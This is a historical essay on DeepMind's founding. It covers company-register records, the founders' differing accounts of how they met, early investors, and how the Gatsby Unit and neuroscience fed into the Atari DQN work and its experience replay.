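DeepMind has several possible starting dates because its founders named it in public before it legally existed. The table combines the date of the Summit talk with entries from *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* and *People for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, both from Companies House, the official British register of companies.

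| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August 2010 | Hassabis speaks at the Singularity Summit, where the name DeepMind first appears in public |
| 23 September 2010 | The legal company comes into existence as Friars 2022 Limited |
| 15 November 2010 | Friars 2022 becomes DeepMind Technologies Limited |
| 7 December 2010 | Hassabis becomes a director and Suleyman becomes company secretary |
| 23 February 2011 | Luke Nosek of Founders Fund joins the board |
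| 23 December 2011 | Legg, Suleyman and Tallinn become directors |

Friars 2022 was probably a shelf company, an empty company that lawyers register in advance and later hand to a client. Its only director was Tom Pickthorn, a solicitor with an address in Cambridge, who resigned on the day Hassabis took over. The company was legally formed on 23 September. The usual founding date, 15 November 2010, is the day it changed its name.

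Thiel's money probably arrived later still. Nosek joined the board in February 2011, and Companies House records that DeepMind issued new shares two days later. It had also issued shares on 22 December 2010, which may have gone to the founders or to smaller investors. Founders Fund more likely bought the February shares, since investors who buy a large stake often take a board seat at the same time. If so, the founders waited about six months for the money after meeting Thiel.

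Legg became a director more than a year after Hassabis, but he had joined before then, since his 2011 paper with Veness already gave DeepMind as his affiliation. Suleyman had a formal position, as secretary, from the company's first weeks under its new name.

The list of directors also shows that the founders didn't always hold most of the board seats, though a DeepMind spokesperson later told Pulse that "the founders always held a board majority". From February to December 2011, Hassabis was the only founder on a three-person board, with Nosek and David Gammon, a British director who had joined on the same day as Nosek. When Gammon left, the founders took three of the five seats. Their share fell to half in June 2013, when Bart Swanson became the sixth director. The founders may still have had a majority of the votes throughout if the company's rules gave them extra ones.

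### Later backers, and Thiel's second thoughts

The second round seems to have begun at the end of 2011. Tallinn joined the board on 23 December, and DeepMind issued more shares five days later. Tallinn had a strong interest in the risks of advanced AI, so he probably shared Legg's concern about safety.

Through Thiel, Hassabis met Elon Musk, who ran SpaceX and the car company Tesla. Huxiu reports that Musk invested $5 million and that safety was his main concern too. He thought something so important to society's future should be in responsible hands. In 2013 the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, whose venture capital firm is Horizons Ventures, also invested. Solina Chau represented him in the deal.

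Geoffrey Hinton, the Gatsby's founding director, also held a tiny stake in DeepMind. He had left the unit eight years before Hassabis arrived. According to Huxiu, the two met briefly at MIT in 2009, so even this connection may have come more from Hassabis's time in America than from the Gatsby.

In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, won a major image-recognition contest and set off a race to hire AI researchers. DeepMind now needed much more money to pay its staff. Thiel had been attracted to AI as an unpopular bet, and he hesitated to invest again now that it was popular and DeepMind's shares were expensive. His hesitation disappointed Hassabis.

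According to Millicosm, Hassabis was soon spending half his time looking for money in California, and he hated it. That helps explain why he was willing to sell to Google less than three years after Founders Fund joined the board.

### The attic in Russell Square

DeepMind's first office was an attic in Russell Square, in central London. Companies House lists Gammon, a director only in 2011, at the fourth floor of 55 and 56 Russell Square, which fits that description. UCL's main buildings and the Gatsby were each a few minutes' walk away, on opposite sides of the square.

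## What have the founders said since, and how much did the Gatsby matter?

The founders now give the Gatsby Unit a small part in the story. Hassabis has given most of the interviews, and he talks mainly about chess, games and his doctorate. Suleyman never worked at the unit. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he says AI became real to him in 2012, when he watched a program learn an Atari game in DeepMind's first office.

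All three founders still have reason to care how people tell the story. Legg was Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist when he recorded *The arrival of AGI* (2025), and Suleyman joined Microsoft in 2024. Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 to become its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

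Mallaby's biography draws on the most interviews. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that he told a London audience he had talked to 100 other people, in addition to his thirty hours with Hassabis. These people include an unnamed "estranged cofounder", presumably Suleyman, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. But the first conversations between Hassabis and Legg were private, so even Mallaby's account of them depends on what the two men say.

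### A colleague or a lecturer?

In the usual version, Legg and Hassabis met as fellow postdocs. Live Forever Club's *Shane Legg* reproduces what looks like a company biography, which places their first meeting at the Gatsby "while studying the brain's algorithmic organisation". The biography omits who approached whom.

In the documentary *The Thinking Game* (2025), Hassabis says he thought "someone in this building" ought to be as interested in general intelligence as he was, and then Legg's name came up. He doesn't name the building, but he almost certainly means the Gatsby's, because he and Legg both worked there.

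TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, gives a different account, in which Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on AI safety. This is a weak source, because someone has condensed what Mallaby said about what other people told him. The account is still plausible, because Legg gave a talk on the singularity at the Gatsby in late 2009, and his Halloween talk at Birkbeck ended with a warning about AGI. If Hassabis went to one of these, or to a similar earlier talk, he could have met Legg both as a colleague and at a lecture.

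In the lecture version, safety is part of DeepMind's story from the first meeting. That fits a company whose founders later made safety a condition of selling to Google, with a ban on weapons work and an independent committee to oversee AGI. But in the documents from 2009 and 2010, Legg is the one who worries about safety, so the lecture is better evidence of his interests at the time than of what Hassabis saw in him.

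### How secret was it?

In the film, Hassabis says that he and Legg knew nobody in academia would support them, and that AI was "almost an embarrassing word" there. One of the two recalls feeling that they were "the keepers of a secret".

Legg's 2009 remark about researchers who feared being called cranks supports the account of embarrassment. The secrecy is harder to accept, because Legg wrote a blog and gave public talks. The film includes footage of him telling an audience that he and "my colleague Demis Hassabis" were looking for ways to use ideas from theoretical neuroscience. When Harry Stebbings asked Hassabis in *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution* whether his date for AGI had changed, Hassabis brought up the blog posts in which Legg used to predict when it would arrive.

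The founders may have kept quiet about the company. For its first two years, DeepMind had no website and didn't disclose its office address. One job candidate, worried that the interview was a scam that could end in kidnapping, told a spouse exactly where it was. Those years may have affected how the founders remember the years before DeepMind.

### Whose idea was the company?

Hassabis says in the film that he "convinced Shane" to start a company. He gave his reasons in 2019 in *Demis Hassabis: The interview*, an episode of DeepMind's podcast. Academic research moved too slowly for him, and European investors wanted ten times their money back within three to five years. He needed an investor who would wait ten or even twenty years for a thousandfold return.

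This account is one man's memory of a private conversation. Legg had already blogged in favour of funding AGI with venture capital, so he can't have needed much persuading that private money was the way to build it. Hassabis, who had run a company before, may have persuaded him to found one himself instead of hoping somebody else would fund the field.

Hassabis also said in 2019 that he, Legg and Suleyman knew no one in California. That is hard to reconcile with Millicosm's account, in which Legg's contacts at the Singularity Institute led them to Thiel. Hassabis may only have meant that they knew no investors. Even so, he credits a year of preparation and a good remark about chess, and leaves out Legg's contacts.

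### The plan since he was sixteen

Hassabis often presents his career as preparation for DeepMind. *Probably the smartest brain in Britain* (Whipple, 2018) quotes him as calling it "a pretty coordinated plan" that began when he was 16 and working on *Theme Park*. The plan was to learn theory at Cambridge, learn to run a company at Elixir, and then get "a source of ideas other than computer science" from his doctorate.

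If that is right, Hassabis came to the Gatsby late in a plan he had already made. But events were less tidy than this account suggests. Whipple writes that Hassabis closed Elixir once he had learnt enough, whereas Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that Hassabis killed the company by demanding too much of its engineers. Millicosm adds that Elixir's big game, *Republic: The Revolution*, came out late, in a reduced form, and disappointed players. The company's failure would have given Hassabis an ordinary reason to go back to university, whatever he hoped to do afterwards.

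The last part of the plan has better support because Hassabis described it much the same way in his 2010 interview. In the film, someone who seems to have known him at UCL recalls asking what he wanted from a neuroscience doctorate. Hassabis answered that he wanted to solve intelligence.

### Dopamine as a reason to keep going

Hassabis has been clearer about what DeepMind owed to neuroscience in general. In the 2019 podcast he said it could suggest new algorithms or show that an existing one was worth more effort. His example of the second use was reinforcement learning. He reasoned, much as Legg had in 2009, that because the brain uses it, an early failure was a reason to push harder.

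In a lecture at the University of Oxford in February 2016, Hassabis said that solving reinforcement learning would be "sufficient" for human-level intelligence, because the human brain learns that way. He gave the monkey studies of the late 1990s as his evidence. Dayan helped to explain this dopamine research, which makes it the most direct link between the Gatsby's director and DeepMind's strategy. But Hassabis overstated the case, because the brain also does a great deal else. The evidence supports only his 2019 wording, that reinforcement learning could be one component.

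DeepMind soon needed that encouragement, because for some time its program couldn't score at all in its first Atari game, *Pong*. In the film, one of the team recalls telling Legg that perhaps they were wrong. The program then won a point, and later a game, and three months after that no human could beat it.

But the main paper on dopamine was older than the Gatsby, so people could learn about dopamine without working there. Being in Dayan's group gave Legg someone to ask about it.

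### Replay, from the hippocampus to Atari

DeepMind called its Atari program the Deep Q-Network, or DQN. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), and an improved version in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015).

The program received only the pixels on the screen, about 30,000 numbers per frame, and the score. Nobody told it the rules or which object it controlled. A neural network took in the last few frames and estimated, for each possible move a in the current situation s, the total future score Q(s,a). The program usually made the move with the highest estimate and sometimes tried a random one. It learned from this error:

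δ = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

This is almost the temporal-difference error from the dopamine research, except that the program estimates the value of moves as well as situations, and "max" means that it uses the value of the best next move, a′. Chris Watkins devised this method, called Q-learning, in 1989. In 1992 Watkins and Dayan proved that it finds the right values, provided that the learner stores a separate value for every combination of situation and move and keeps trying them all. Dayan therefore helped to establish the method behind DeepMind's first success, but six years before the Gatsby opened.

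The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which don't store a separate entry for each situation. When a network adjusts its estimate for one situation, it also changes its estimates for others. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so repeated adjustments for one situation can make the other estimates much worse. If the bat stays on the left of the screen for a minute, the network learns only about the left during that time and may lose what it had learned about the right.

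DQN avoided much of this through experience replay. It stored its most recent million steps, each with the situation, the move, the points and what happened next. For every update it drew 32 of them at random, which mixed old and new experiences. In the 2015 tests, removing replay cut the score in *Breakout*, where the player knocks down a wall with a ball, from about 317 to about 10. In *Space Invaders* the score fell from about 1,089 to 373.

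The 2013 version played seven games, beating earlier learning programs on six and an expert human on three. The 2015 version played 49 games, all with the same settings, and reached more than three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. In *Breakout* it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and bounce the ball behind it. It scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to complete a long series of steps before earning any points.

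Hassabis and his co-authors wrote in their 2017 paper on neuroscience and AI that theories of the brain's memory systems "directly inspired" experience replay. According to the theory they meant, the hippocampus stores an event quickly and replays it later, often during sleep, so that the cortex can learn from it gradually, alongside older memories, without overwriting them.

Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay in the early 1990s to help learning robots get more out of each experience. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published the classic statement of the memory theory later, in 1995. DeepMind's 2013 paper credits experience replay to Lin. The 2015 paper calls it "biologically inspired" and also cites research on the brain.

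Replay was already Hassabis's main example at the Singularity Summit in 2010, so he didn't make up the connection afterwards. The brain research most likely convinced him that a technique engineers already had was important. That influence came from neuroscience, and especially from his doctoral work on the hippocampus under Maguire, more than from the Gatsby.

The unit had more influence on a later DeepMind program. In 2007 Máté Lengyel and Dayan argued that an animal new to a task may do best by remembering single successes and repeating them until it has enough experience to learn reliable values. Charles Blundell, who did his doctorate at the Gatsby, and colleagues at DeepMind built a program on this principle, described in *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016), six years after the company was founded. At first, the program learned several games much faster than DQN.

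### Who did the work?

The 2013 Atari paper had seven authors, none of whom came from the Gatsby. Daan Wierstra and Alex Graves had doctorates from IDSIA, Legg's old institute in Switzerland. Volodymyr Mnih came from Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, and Koray Kavukcuoglu from New York University. Martin Riedmiller was a professor in Freiburg, and Ioannis Antonoglou was at the start of his career. Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind day to day, having taken over from Hassabis in August 2026.

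The seventh was David Silver, who belonged to Hassabis's circle. He told Whipple that they met at about 15, when Hassabis used to come up from London to win the prize money at chess tournaments in Suffolk. They were at Cambridge together and then at Elixir, and Silver was exhausted by the time he left the company. Millicosm suggests that Silver was still sore about Elixir when Hassabis was looking for a co-founder, which is partly why Hassabis turned to Legg. After Elixir, Silver studied reinforcement learning in Canada under Richard Sutton, and DeepMind needed him to finish the Atari work.

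Joel Veness, who had worked with Hutter on MC-AIXI and with Legg on measuring intelligence, is an author of the 2015 paper. So is Dharshan Kumaran, who had worked with Hassabis on his study of amnesia.

Several Gatsby researchers joined DeepMind over the next few years. Besides Blundell, they included Andriy Mnih and Nicolas Heess, who had been postdocs at the unit, and Arthur Guez, whose doctorate Silver and Dayan supervised. Guez worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The unit was a useful source of recruits, but DeepMind's first important result depended much more on recruits from Switzerland and North America and on an old friend.

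### London

Hassabis gives London more credit than he gives the Gatsby. Ahmed quotes him as saying in 2026, "I knew there was the talent here." Hassabis added that American companies were overlooking that talent, and that he expected DeepMind to have the field to itself for four or five years. In the film he mentions people trained at Cambridge, Oxford and UCL, and says that Silicon Valley's habit of dropping one company and starting another was wrong for research that would take decades.

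The makeup of the Atari team only partly supports his claim, since most members had trained abroad. London's advantage may have come as much from the lack of rivals as from the local talent.

He also has a more romantic reason. The physicist Leo Szilard is said to have thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 while crossing a road near Russell Square. Mallaby recalls Hassabis saying that the crossing was just outside DeepMind's first office, and that this was perfect because "we are the new Manhattan Project".

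Hassabis told the Nobel Prize website in October 2024 that the golden age of Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research centre, had inspired the research culture he wanted. He didn't mention the Gatsby, although it too had brought researchers from several fields together in one building and given them years of secure funding.

### Would it have happened anyway?

There is a good case that the Gatsby's role was small. Legg had finished a thesis on machine superintelligence before he arrived, and Hassabis had been working towards AGI since 2005. Hassabis knew Suleyman through his family, and the founders found funding through the Singularity Summit. The research on dopamine and replay was published in journals anyone could read.

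Legg and Hassabis might also have met without the unit. Hutter and Silver both helped write MC-AIXI, the program in Legg's Birkbeck talk, and either could have introduced Legg to Hassabis. Hassabis could also have walked over to Birkbeck for the talk.

But none of that had brought them together before 2009, and the timing mattered. They had about two years to hire and experiment before AlexNet's victory in 2012 made neural networks fashionable. If they had met in 2012, they would have been looking for their first researchers when much richer companies were starting to bid for the same people. Thiel, who preferred to invest in unpopular ideas, might not have been interested.

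Hassabis also needed a partner who wanted AGI. Silver wasn't ready to join another of his companies, and few scientists in London would admit to having that goal. The Gatsby hired both Legg, a theorist of ideal agents, and Hassabis, an experimenter who studied amnesia, which very few departments would have done in 2009.
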